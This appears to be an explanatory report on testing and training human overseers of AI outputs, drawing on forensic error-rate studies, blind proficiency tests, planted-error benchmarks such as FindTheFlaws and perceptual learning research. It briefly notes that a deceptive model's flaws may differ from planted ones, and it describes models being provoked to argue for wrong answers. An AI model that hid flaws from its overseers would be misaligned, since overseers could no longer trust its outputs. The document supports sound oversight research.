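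The full table also shows whether an inconclusive answer is evidence for or against a match. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) found that undecided responses in the 2011 fingerprint study were 2.2 times as likely when the two prints came from the same source as when they did not. In a large study of bullets, they were about three times as likely when the bullets came from different guns. An inconclusive result in the bullet study was therefore evidence of innocence, yet Luby and Kadane cite work suggesting that prosecutors may present such results as evidence of guilt.

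### Equal skill, different thresholds

An overseer who may answer "unsure" has two cut-offs instead of one. They pass an output that gives a weak impression of being flawed, flag one that gives a strong impression, and answer "unsure" in between. Suppose two overseers both have a d′ of 2, but one answers "unsure" only within a quarter of a standard deviation of the midpoint between the two curves, and the other does so within a full standard deviation.

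| Flawed outputs | Narrow band of doubt | Wide band of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Unsure | 12.1% | 47.7% |
| Passed | 10.6% | 2.3% |
| Miss rate, leaving out unsure answers | 12.0% | 4.4% |
| Miss rate, counting unsure answers as misses | 22.7% | 50.0% |

The two overseers are equally good at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, but their miss rates depend on how unsure answers are counted. If unsure answers never count as misses, the overseer with the wide unsure band misses less than a quarter as many flaws as the other. If they always count, that overseer misses more than twice as many. Leaving unsure answers out still favours the overseer with the wide band. Even if both formed identical impressions of every output, they would give different answers on 36% of them, always because one was sure and the other was not.

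Fingerprint examiners differ in much the same way. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues tried to predict whether each participant in the 2011 study would call a given latent good enough for identification, using only latents on which examiners had disagreed. When they predicted that an examiner would agree with most of the others, they were wrong 19% of the time. Accounting for how readily that examiner accepted latents in general reduced this to 14%. The same adjustment reduced wrong predictions from 20% to 15% for exclusions of non-mated pairs, but only from 20% to 18% for identifications.

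Much of the remaining disagreement came from examiners who were inconsistent on prints near their own thresholds. An examiner with a 90% chance of accepting a latent fingerprint will give different answers on two occasions 18% of the time, and the retest results closely matched this pattern.

Some examiners who reach conclusions more often than their colleagues are also more skilled. One participant identified 69% of mated pairs and excluded 95% of non-mated pairs, compared with averages of 41% and 59% for the others, and made slightly fewer false exclusions than average. Another participant also reached more conclusions than average, but wrongly excluded 33% of mated pairs, compared with 5.5% for the others. An employer who counted only how often these two reached a conclusion would miss this difference in accuracy.

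Luby and Kadane try to divide responsibility for inconclusive answers between the examiners and the items. They imagine eight examiners who each judge the same four items, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners answered "inconclusive" to every item and the other six never did, the examiners are responsible. If all eight gave that answer to the same item and to no other, that item is responsible. For real data, they calculate how much the rate of inconclusive answers varies between examiners and how much it varies between items. The proportion of inconclusive answers they count against the examiners is the examiners' share of the total variation.

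For the 2011 fingerprint data, this share was about 7% on mated pairs and 20% on non-mated pairs. Adding it to the outright errors gives "failure rates" of 10.6% on mated pairs and 4.2% on non-mated pairs, compared with the 7.5% and 0.1% that the original study reported. For bullets from different guns, the failure rate was 50.7% instead of 0.8%, even among examiners willing to rule out a match based on fine marks.

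The method still relies on agreement, because if every examiner were too cautious about the same item, their caution would be attributed to the item. It can also make following a laboratory rule look like a weakness. Some firearms laboratories, including the FBI's, forbid examiners to rule out a match from fine marks alone unless they have the gun. For many pairs from different guns, an examiner who follows such a rule can't give the right answer, however clearly they see the difference.

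### Critics of the firearms studies

Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, reviewed 28 studies and concluded that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown. They criticise the studies for mishandling inconclusive answers, neglecting missing ones, not calculating sample sizes in advance, using unrepresentative guns and examiners, and reporting overly narrow confidence intervals.

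One of Cuellar and colleagues' main examples is the firearms study by Monson and colleagues, which the FBI ran with the Ames Laboratory. The study reported a false identification rate of about 0.9% for cartridge cases. Cuellar and colleagues recalculated this rate using a method that US regulators recommend for medical tests. The rate was 0.9% when they counted every inconclusive as an exclusion and 51.4% when they counted every inconclusive as an identification. The higher figure assumes that examiners would have declared a match in every doubtful case, which is very unlikely. The range therefore shows how much the inconclusives could change the rate, but not where the true rate lies.

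The study's reported confidence interval, 0.55% to 1.57%, also ignores differences between guns. Yet examiners correctly excluded anywhere from 26% to 86% of different-gun comparisons, depending on which of 27 pistols of the same model they were examining. When Cuellar and colleagues allowed for such differences, the upper end of the interval rose to at least 18%.

The study used 37 guns for cartridge cases, enough for 18 separate pairs. In the extreme case where errors depended entirely on which guns were compared, thousands of answers would give no more information than a test of 18 items, and even a perfect score on 18 items is compatible with an error rate of 18%. That figure is a rate that so few guns cannot rule out, not an estimate of how often examiners are wrong.

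*Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) defends the study's design. The researchers kept examiners and experimenters apart, called widely for volunteers, excluded the FBI's own examiners to avoid a conflict of interest, and chose guns and ammunition likely to produce difficult comparisons. Choosing difficult comparisons is a good answer to the objection that the test was too easy. But deliberately difficult specimens don't represent casework either, and the test could have been harder than real work while the participants were better than average.

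Every black-box study that Khan and Carriquiry know of used volunteers. The FBI and Ames study also accepted only members of the main professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the United States. Khan and Carriquiry checked the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database and found that only 38% were both current members of the association and publicly employed. Those CVs are not a representative sample, and nobody knows the error rates of the people the study would have excluded. Even so, accredited laboratories must test their examiners, so excluding everyone else probably lowers the measured error rate.

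Despite their flaws, the FBI and Ames studies show that examiners use "inconclusive" in very different ways and that some pistols are much harder to judge than others. Neither finding requires the volunteers to be typical. Chin, Growns and colleagues observe in *Towards cumulative forensic science* that one could read Cuellar and colleagues as saying that some flawed studies are fit only for planning. Applying that view here would mean discarding both findings.

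### People who drop out and items they skip

Some participants enrol and never answer anything, and others answer only part of the test. About a third of those who enrolled in the 2011 fingerprint study gave no answers, and the figure was similar in studies of palm prints, footwear and firearms. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that participants in the FBI and Ames study also left about 35% of their assigned comparisons unanswered. The 2011 study had almost no unanswered items, but it excluded people who did not finish.

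Missing answers would do little harm if they resembled the rest, but if people skip the items they find hard, the measured error rate is too low. In the FBI and Ames study, examiners made 20 false identifications in 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, or 0.7%. Suppose 35% of such comparisons went unanswered and examiners would have made false identifications on 5% of those. The true rate would then be 2.2%, about three times the reported one. Nobody knows whether 5% is realistic, because the researchers did not publish which items examiners skipped.

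The best evidence that answers do not go missing at random is modest and comes from the palm print study. Of 197 examiners, 49 left more than half of their 75 items blank. Examiners employed outside the United States made a disproportionate share of the study's false identifications. They were 19% of all examiners but 29% of those 49. A difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. Khan and Carriquiry found a similar link for unaccredited laboratories, but none for two other characteristics associated with errors.

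The 2025 fingerprint study made selective skipping harder. To and Cuellar explain that examiners could not skip or reorder pairs, so anyone who reached a difficult pair had to answer it or stop. The 156 participants returned about 91% of the 15,600 assigned responses. Organisers of overseer tests can easily copy this rule, provided they also report how many people stopped and where.

### Reporting an overseer's error rate

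When an overseer escalates an output, somebody else has to review it. Suppose the two overseers with a d′ of 2 each review 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. The one with the narrow band passes about 11 flawed outputs and escalates 1,210 outputs, flawed or not. The one with the wide band passes about 2 and escalates 4,770. If a second reviewer catches 80% of the flaws that reach them, 13 flawed outputs slip through with the narrow band and 12 with the wide band. The wide band's apparent advantage almost disappears, and it gives the second reviewer about four times as much work. An employer should therefore report the error rate of the whole process alongside each overseer's own answers.

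The organiser of a test can also find out how overseers would have judged the outputs they were unsure about. Luby and Kadane describe a firearms study in which examiners first had to choose "same source" or "different source" and then say whether they would have answered "inconclusive" in a real case. If overseers did the same, the organiser could calculate d′ from the forced choices and check whether the outputs they were unsure about were the ones they got wrong.

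The basic result to publish is a table showing how many flawed and how many sound outputs the overseers passed, flagged, marked as unsure or left unanswered. If overseers can express degrees of doubt, the report should say which answers count as errors. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues measured a false exclusion rate of 22.1% in a test of difficult fingerprints. The rate would have been 14.6% without the exclusions that examiners called borderline, and 28.2% if inconclusive answers that leaned towards exclusion had counted as exclusions.

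The report should also break the results down by difficulty. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, used software to sort 373 latent prints by quality. Examiners reached a wrong conclusion on 4.5% of the good prints and 16.7% of the worst, and their rate of inconclusive answers was 27.8% on the good prints and 52.4% on the worst. An average over both groups would mostly reflect how many bad prints the researchers included.

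Difficult items can also overturn a conclusion about safeguards. In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false identification. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues later tested pairs chosen because they were likely to cause errors. False identifications rose from 0.1% to 0.9%, and on some pairs different examiners made the same one. The researchers withdrew the general claim that a blind second check would have caught such errors.

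A confidence interval has to allow for variation among both reviewers and items. In the test of AI-scored teaching videos, 12 reviewers caught an average of 44% of 26 planted errors. Treating their 312 judgments as independent gives an interval of about 38% to 50%. If catching an error depended entirely on which error it was, there would effectively be only 26 observations, and the interval would be 25% to 63%. Medical researchers face the same problem when several doctors read the same scans. The US Food and Drug Administration provides free software that handles both sources of variation and estimates how many reviewers and items a study will need.

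## Proficiency tests and planted errors

The fingerprint and firearms studies measured how often examiners in general make mistakes, but an employer usually needs to know whether a particular overseer is good enough to approve medical notes or code. This requires a proficiency test, in which one person or laboratory receives items with known answers.

A study of a profession can give each participant a different random selection of items, because differences in difficulty average out over 150 or more people. But one person's error rate may be high only because they drew harder prints, so CSAFE warns that raw error rates from the FBI's studies cannot show how much individual examiners differ.

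### Commercial tests

Accredited forensic laboratories must give their examiners regular proficiency tests. Most of these tests come from a commercial vendor, and the examiners know when they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) cites several critics who find such tests too easy. Nearly every item leads to a clear match or a clear exclusion, whereas the damaged bullets and smudged prints in casework often support neither. Commercial incentives may also keep the tests easy, since a laboratory that needs its examiners to pass has little reason to buy a harder test.

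The packaging, paperwork and case numbers also reveal which samples are tests, so examiners may take more care with them than usual. The best direct evidence that this matters is a US study from 1977, described in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Laboratories received some samples openly marked as tests and others that looked like routine submissions. Both false positives and false negatives were more frequent on the disguised samples.

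### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police, began slipping mock cases into its ordinary workload in September 2015. Staff in a separate quality division invent them. For a fingerprint case, they take a false name from a website, a case number from the police records system and a street address from an online map. A volunteer touches a clean surface, sometimes twisting the finger to distort the print. Staff then dust the print, lift it with tape, stick it to a police card and add a sketch of the supposed scene.

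The databases cause more trouble than the props. The police let the laboratory enter volunteers' prints in the local fingerprint database under aliases, but the same people are in the state and federal databases under their real names. The laboratory therefore always makes the mock cases burglaries, car thefts or other non-violent crimes, for which it searches only the local database. Police officers also had to let the quality division request analyses in their names. In firearms cases, staff mark each bullet with invisible ink to record which gun fired it. For 12 comparisons, the ink was missing or had rubbed off, and the section's manager could not work out the right answer.

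Between 2015 and 2018 the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples and completed 901. Analysts recognised 51 as tests, so the disguise usually worked, although that count misses any suspicions analysts kept to themselves. In blood-alcohol testing, where the right answer is a measured concentration, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that analysts correctly found no alcohol in all 89 alcohol-free samples.

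The firearms results are harder to interpret. In 51 mock cases, examiners never declared a match between different guns or excluded a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" on 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite right answer, including 74% of those between different guns. (Neuman and colleagues report 40.3% overall because they include 29 items unfit for comparison.) The laboratory accepts technically sound inconclusive answers as satisfactory, and it deliberately included poor specimens. Even if every comparison were independent, finding no false identifications among 143 pairs from different guns would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

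Blind tests measure a whole system, so it is hard to tell which part caused an error. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* covers 376 prints in 144 mock cases. Examiners made no false identifications, but they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database. Most of these misses came from the search software, which listed the right person among its top ten candidates only 41.7% of the time. When the right person was listed, examiners overlooked them only twice. Under Houston's rules, an examiner who finds no match has done the job properly if the right person was not on the list. An organisation that tests overseers this way should record whether the overseer had the evidence needed to find the flaw.

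The firearms tests also provide little information about any one examiner. The section had 11 examiners and has aimed since 2018 for one mock case a month, or roughly one per examiner per year. Two examiners have to agree on every conclusion, so a satisfactory result may hide an error by the first that the second corrected.

Few laboratories have copied Houston's blind testing. For *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, Gardner and Neuman (2023) surveyed 338 examiners and found no strong feelings either way about the tests. Examiners whose laboratories already used blind tests viewed them more favourably. Experience with the tests may have improved their opinion, or laboratories with willing staff may have been more likely to start using them.

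Planting a flawed AI output in an overseer's queue should be easier than planting a test bullet in a police property room, but some of the same problems remain. A mock clinical note needs a matching consultation for the overseer to check it against. If the organiser instead alters a real note and the overseer approves it, someone must intercept the note before it reaches the patient's file.

### Separating skill from difficulty

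Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates people's skill and items' difficulty together. In its simplest form, the chance that a person gets an item right is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's skill and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the person has a 50% chance of success. Suppose two overseers both have a skill of 1. One receives flaws with a difficulty of −1 and catches 88% of them, while the other receives flaws with a difficulty of 1 and catches 50%. Judged by raw scores alone, the first overseer would look much more skilled, although their skill is the same.

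The difficulties are unknown, so the analyst estimates them by comparing different people's answers on the same flaws. If most other people also missed the flaws that the second overseer missed, those flaws were probably hard. A computer searches for the skill and difficulty values that make everyone's answers most likely. CSAFE researchers have applied such models to fingerprint proficiency tests and to the 2011 black-box study.

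The model also implies that an easy test measures skill less precisely. The information an item gives about a person's skill is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the person's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when P is 0.5 and about 0.02 when P is 0.98, so a test made up of items with P = 0.98 would need about 330 of them to match the precision of 26 items with P = 0.5.

If the organiser of an AI oversight test scores only flawed outputs, an overseer who flags everything will appear to have unlimited skill. The organiser can avoid this by fitting the model separately to flawed and sound outputs, or by showing the outputs in pairs, one flawed and one sound. Fitting the model also requires many people to judge the same items, so an employer with three overseers would have to use difficulty estimates from a larger group.

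### Planted errors, labelled errors and later discoveries

A test of overseers needs outputs with known flaws, and there are three ways to get them. The organiser can plant errors, as some researchers have done in papers sent to peer reviewers. Experts can search real AI outputs for errors and label them. Or the organiser can wait for errors to be discovered when the outputs are used.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built the five sets of AI-checking problems in *FindTheFlaws* by both planting and labelling errors. For a set of programming problems, they had GPT-4 insert a subtle bug into working code, ran tests to confirm that the bug was real, and kept only bugs that GPT-4 then failed to find. For a medical set, they collected GPT-4's own answers to exam questions, mostly ones it had got wrong, and had two clinicians evaluate each answer. In another collection, CELS, models argued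 for each of two opposite answers to questions in law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language with strict grammar), and experts marked the flawed sentences. These errors fall between planted and natural ones, because the models made them but the researchers provoked many of them by asking the models to argue for the wrong answer.

Human experts' results on these sets varied widely:

| Material | Source of the flaws | Flaws caught | False alarms | d′ |
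|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | Natural | 44% | 8% | 1.3 |
| Surgery arguments (three clinicians voting) | Provoked | 90% | 9% | 2.6 |
| Legal arguments | Provoked | 82% | 4% | 2.7 |
| Lojban arguments | Provoked | 87% | 1% | 3.4 |
| Python programs | Planted | 98% | 1% | 4.4 |

These results don't show that planted errors are always easier to catch, because the subjects differ and a programmer can run the code. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers decided what counted as a flaw. In CELS, about 18% of sentences drew an objection from only one expert. Recchia and colleagues labelled these "ambiguous" and left them out of the scoring. That is sensible if the aim is reliable ground truth, but it makes the test easier, and a test of subtle flaws should include those that one competent expert notices and another misses.

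The opposite labelling error occurs when every expert misses a flaw and the output goes into the test as sound. All 12 video reviewers accepted the misplaced DNA copying, so a test that used their consensus as ground truth would have contained this error. In the medical set, neither clinician reached the official answer on 97 of 319 questions. The clinicians or the answer key may have been wrong, or British-trained doctors may follow different practice from the American exam. The researchers set all 97 aside. Natural errors also go out of date. Those in *FindTheFlaws* came from models of 2023 and 2024, and newer models may fail in other ways.

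Planting gives the organiser control over the type and number of flaws, but a planted flaw may not be a real one. When Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 corrupt worked solutions in mathematics and science, they had to discard many of the results, and four of the corrupted solutions they kept still reached the right answer. They acknowledge that planted flaws may also differ from those a deceptive model would produce. Planting can also leave traces. If someone changes an AI's score but not the explanation beneath it, an overseer can catch the error from the mismatch without checking the underlying work.

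Flaws discovered later are real and mattered to somebody, but relying on them leaves out every flaw that nobody has found. Suppose an overseer reviews 100 flawed outputs, catches 60 and passes 40, of which users later discover 10. The recorded hit rate will be 86% (60 of 70) instead of the true 60%. If users become more alert and discover 20, the recorded rate falls to 75% although the overseer has not changed. The FBI's false match in the Madrid case came to light because the Spanish police matched the print to somebody else. Otherwise it would have remained in the records as a correct identification.

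Whichever source the organiser uses, the test should ask overseers to say what is wrong. In the medical set, the expert's description of the error matched the reference description for only 34% of the flawed answers. In a set of arguments about code, experts judged 92% correctly, but their descriptions matched the reference for only 60% of the flawed arguments. These figures may be too low, because an AI model did the matching and two people can describe the same error differently. Even so, some flags counted as hits were probably raised for the wrong reason.

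### The planted errors in EduPanel

In the EduPanel study of AI-scored teaching videos, 12 reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors, with a 10% false-alarm rate. The study shows how much the detection rate depends on which errors are chosen. Dong and colleagues altered 34 scores but analyzed only 26. They excluded alterations where the reviewers' own scores showed no clear consensus, and those that a reviewer could not detect without knowledge from outside the video. The screening was necessary because an altered score that might be right can't be counted as an error. But it also removed errors like the one about DNA, which only someone who knows the biology would catch, so reviewers may well catch fewer than 44% of comparable errors in practice.

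The planted errors were also unrepresentative in size. The AI's real scores differed from the adjudicated ones in 47% of cases, but by two points or more in only 8%. Every planted error was at least two points, so the test left out the one-point errors that the AI made most often. Since reviewers caught only 29% of the two-point errors, they would probably catch few one-point errors. The study also excluded six unaltered scores that were more than a point off, so it cannot show whether reviewers treat real errors like planted ones.

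Reviewers who noticed an error often did not change their own ratings. They revised their scores in 21% of judgments on planted errors and in 17% of judgments on sound AI scores. Reviewers had scored every video before they saw the AI's score, so those who realised that the AI was wrong had good reason to keep their own. Dong and colleagues' conclusion that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it is therefore too harsh. The main danger is that a reviewer abandons a good score for a planted one, and this was rare. About 17% of the revisions on planted errors, or roughly 11 of 312 judgments, moved towards the planted score and away from the correct one. The study did not let reviewers reject or correct the AI's score, which an overseer would have to do at work.

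### Fifty-nine flaws without a miss

Suppose an employer wants to show that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of flaws. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n flaws in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%. For all but very small n, that is about 3/n:

| Flaws caught without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
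|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The overseer therefore has to catch 59 flaws in a row. If one miss is allowed, the test needs 93 flaws. The 59-flaw test would also fail most overseers who miss only 2% of flaws, even though they comfortably meet the requirement, because they have a 30% chance of catching all 59.

If the employer relies on natural flaws and 1% of outputs are flawed, the overseer will need about 5,900 reviews to encounter 59 of them. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 1,000 hours, and somebody else must establish which outputs were flawed. If the employer instead plants an error in one output in 20, about the proportion of mock cases that Houston aims for in its firearms section, the overseer will encounter 59 planted errors in 1,180 reviews. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. But planting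 errors in one output in 20 makes flaws about six times as common, and people may look harder when they find flaws more often.

This assumes the 59 flaws are a fair sample of those the overseer will face. An employer that cares about several kinds of flaw, such as invented citations and missing drug allergies, would need 59 of each.

Just telling overseers the base rate can also change their judgments. Partway through the medical labelling, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model was right on only 20% of the questions. One clinician, who worked on the whole set, then agreed less often with the model (58% of questions, down from 69%) and more often with the answer key (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians showed no such change.

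### What accreditation and the AI Act require

Forensic accreditation requires examiners to take tests, though the tests are often easy. The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent for overseers. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but it mentions no test, pass mark or error rate.

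These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 26 and the oversight requirements of Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

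The same regulation weakened a broader duty that already applies to all AI systems. Article 4 originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI, as Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) recounts. Companies now only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and need not guarantee "any specific level" in any individual. The change weakens what *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) had counted among the Act's answers to the problem that overseers may know too little to challenge an AI.

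The change does not affect Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems must still have the necessary competence. An employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a training course and no test. Under Article 26, a regulator could reasonably ask how the employer knows that its overseers are competent, and results on planted errors would be better evidence than a certificate of attendance. The Commission has not yet decided what it will expect, but the amended Act requires it to cover Article 26 in its guidelines.

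## Perceptual learning and the conditions under which practice works

When a test shows that an overseer misses too many flaws, the employer has to decide whether training would help. People who have worked for years with fingerprints, X-rays or newly hatched chicks notice differences that beginners overlook. Psychologists call this perceptual learning, a lasting improvement through practice in the ability to tell similar things apart, or in signal detection terms, an increase in d′.

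Scores can also rise for other reasons. A person may learn a rule and apply it without practice. They may memorise the training items, which doesn't help with new ones. Or they may only become more suspicious, which causes more false alarms. A trainer can rule out memorising by testing people on new items. The effect of rules is harder to separate from that of perceptual learning, because a good rule also raises d′ and many courses combine rules with practice.

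A test straight after training can't show that an improvement lasts. In *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*, Krasne, Stevens and colleagues trained people to read heart tracings using 415 examples. To account for both memorising and forgetting, they tested people before training, straight afterwards and after a delay, each time on 30 tracings that were not among the 415.

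### Finding, weighting and ignoring features

A beginner looking at an X-ray or a fingerprint sees many features and doesn't know which ones matter. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson described perceptual learning as learning to select the relevant ones. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017) build on her idea in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*. In their account, practice changes how much weight later stages of the visual system give each feature in the decision, while early stages register features much as before. The learner judges an item, finds out the right answer, and gives slightly more weight to the features that pointed towards it. Over many items, useful features gain weight and useless ones lose it.

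Some arithmetic shows why ignoring things matters. If the features vary independently and equally, the d′ of the overall impression is

d′ = Σwᵢdᵢ / √(Σwᵢ²)

where dᵢ is the d′ a person could achieve from one feature alone and wᵢ is the weight they give it. Suppose one feature has a d′ of 1.5 and three others are worthless. A beginner who weights all four equally has a d′ of 0.75, because the worthless features add noise. Halving the weight on those three raises d′ to 1.13, and ignoring them raises it to 1.5. Further practice will not help unless the learner finds another useful feature.

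This account also explains what practice material should look like. If flawed and sound items differ in many ways, a learner can answer correctly without finding the feature that separates the hard cases, so near-identical pairs of flawed and sound items are valuable. Varied examples keep the learner from relying on a feature that distinguishes only a few of them. Feedback should come while the learner still remembers the item, and it has to be correct, since a wrong answer key moves the weights in the wrong direction.

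### A one-minute rule for sexing chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, when the sexes look almost alike. Professional sexers open the chick's vent, glance at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) interviewed five sexers for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. The sexers had learned on live birds, with experts checking their decisions. They estimated that they needed two to three months to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best.

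Biederman and Shiffrar also observed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important areas in some pictures. They worked out that the bump is convex in males and flat or concave in females. They then wrote instructions, which took about a minute to read, on where to look and what shape to look for. Novices judged 18 pictures twice, and half of them read the instructions in between:

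| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not retested |

Nobody told the novices which answers were right, so those who improved had not memorised them. They had also begun to find the same pictures difficult as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

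The instructed novices could not have replaced the professionals at work. The pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and sexers normally vary the pressure on a live chick to see the bump more clearly. The two groups of novices also came from different universities, so they may have differed in other ways. But the experiment shows that once somebody has identified a feature, a rule can spare learners the slow work of discovering it themselves. Practice remains useful where the rule fails. The sexers had spent much of their later training on very rare types, and Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of these would let trainees compare them side by side.

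### Fingerprint examiners and their trainees

Fingerprint comparison has no equally simple rule. Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014) summarise several of their group's experiments in *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*. In one, Australian examiners were far more accurate than novices, mainly because they were better at recognising when very similar prints came from different people.

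In a follow-up experiment, trainees with an average of three and a half years' experience were about as accurate as qualified examiners with an average of seventeen and a half. New trainees, who had completed a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience, were no better than novices at telling matches from look-alikes, but they were more reluctant to declare a match. The equivalent in AI oversight would be flagging more outputs, both flawed and sound. The experiment compared different people instead of following the same ones over time, so part of the difference between new and experienced trainees could be due to weaker trainees leaving.

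Fingerprint examiners do not seem to succeed by memorising prints. When Thompson and colleagues asked examiners and novices to study a set of prints and recognise them a few minutes later, both groups performed at around chance. Yet examiners could compare two prints accurately after seeing them for only two seconds.

Experts can't fully explain what they have learned. The Psychonomic Society's *When 5 fingers make a person* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners outperformed novices on an unfamiliar fingerprint task that required a coarser judgment than their usual work. Most of the examiners said they did not know how they had approached it, and as a group they were less confident than the novices. An employer who asks the best overseers to write a manual may therefore get an incomplete one. Biederman and Shiffrar avoided this problem by having their expert mark the pictures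 and then looking for the pattern themselves.

In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) derived a rule from statistics instead. Two prints are more likely to come from the same finger if they share a rare feature, such as a ridge that splits and rejoins, than if they share a common one, such as a simple fork. They taught people to look for rare features in a lesson of a few minutes. In an experiment with 348 novices, training raised d′ by about 0.2, from roughly 0.8, while a control group did not improve. In another, the d′ of 52 professional examiners rose from 3.03 to 3.30, but 52 novices did not improve. If the examiners had a neutral cut-off, their gain would reduce errors from about 6.5% to 4.9%.

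The same examiners also received a lesson on rare features of faces. It did not raise their d′ for fingerprints, so the gain from the fingerprint lesson probably did not come just from retaking the test. But the face lesson made them more inclined to say that two prints came from different people, so even an irrelevant lesson can move the cut-off.

### Practice on medical images

Perceptual training modules for doctors, several of them by Philip Kellman, Sally Krasne and their colleagues, replace explanation with rapid practice on many examples. Chen and colleagues describe one in which medical students classified 261 images of skin tissue as healthy or diseased and learned after each answer whether they were right. Half the students finished within 15 minutes, and average accuracy rose by about 13%. In another study, novices practised on 100 pictures that might show melanoma, a skin cancer,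 and their false-alarm rate fell by 19%. They may have raised fewer false alarms only because they flagged fewer pictures overall.

Chen and colleagues trained about 140 people with no medical background to find broken hips on X-rays. Half of the images showed a fracture that surgeons later confirmed. After a wrong answer, the image reappeared with arrows marking any fracture. Accuracy before training was 56%. The researchers estimated that the five best novices in each group would match board-certified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes. The average novice did not reach that level even after 1,280 images.

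The comparison favors the novices because it sets the best fifth of them against the average of only five radiologists. But to avoid picking novices who were merely lucky, the researchers chose the top five on the first half of the final test and measured their accuracy only on the second half. The results were essentially the same with d′ instead of percent correct.

Chen and colleagues found that people who practised on 62 difficult images, four times each, did worse on new images than people who saw 200 unselected ones once. The researchers had expected people to learn faster from difficult images, as artificial neural networks often do. Repetition was probably not the reason, since seeing 320 images twice worked as well as seeing 640 once, though that comparison used much larger sets. Learners may need some obvious examples to find the relevant feature before they can recognise it in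 subtle ones.

Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, trained novices on a task they initially performed at chance. On each trial, they saw a healthy chest X-ray beside one with a tumour, chose the one they thought was diseased, and then clicked where they thought the tumour was. They received feedback on both answers and completed 180 trials a day for four days. In separate tests, they judged single images without feedback. They improved on new images as well as practised ones, although they remained far from perfect. Training with 30 pairs shown six times a day worked as well as training with 60 pairs shown three times a day.

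To test what people had learned, Sha and colleagues also cut up the images. Little of the improvement carried over to new images when people saw only the tumour or only the rest of the X-ray, but they did well when they saw the tumour with some of the tissue around it. They had probably become better at seeing the contrast between the tumour and its surroundings, so training on isolated tumours would have left out part of what they needed to learn.

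Improvement during a course is weaker evidence that practice works. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, Salava and Salmela (2022) gave 39 students picture-based modules before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. The students' accuracy rose, but they were also learning about skin diseases in the course, which may explain some or all of the gain.

### Why gains often stay with the trained material

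The medical trainees improved on new images of the same kind, but practice often has much narrower effects. *Orientation Transfer in Vernier and Stereoacuity Training* describes a classic experiment in which people learned to distinguish two complex striped patterns. Their accuracy rose from near chance to near perfect, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenters rotated the patterns by 90 degrees or changed the stripe spacing. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in perceptual learning*, call this failure to transfer a foundational puzzle of their field.

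One explanation is that practice sharpens the responses of cells in the early visual areas of the brain, each of which responds to a particular orientation in a particular place. The other, which Chen and colleagues assume, is that practice changes how much weight the brain gives to the cells' signals. Practice with vertical stripes would increase the weight on signals from cells that respond to them, but horizontal stripes activate other cells, whose weights would not have changed. *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* describes the dispute as unresolved.

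If reweighting is correct, transfer should depend on how much the old and new tasks have in common. *Selective transfer of perceptual learning in parafoveal second-order motion* supports this prediction. Practice at seeing the motion of patterns defined by differences in contrast or texture also improved the perception of ordinary motion, but not of similar stationary patterns.

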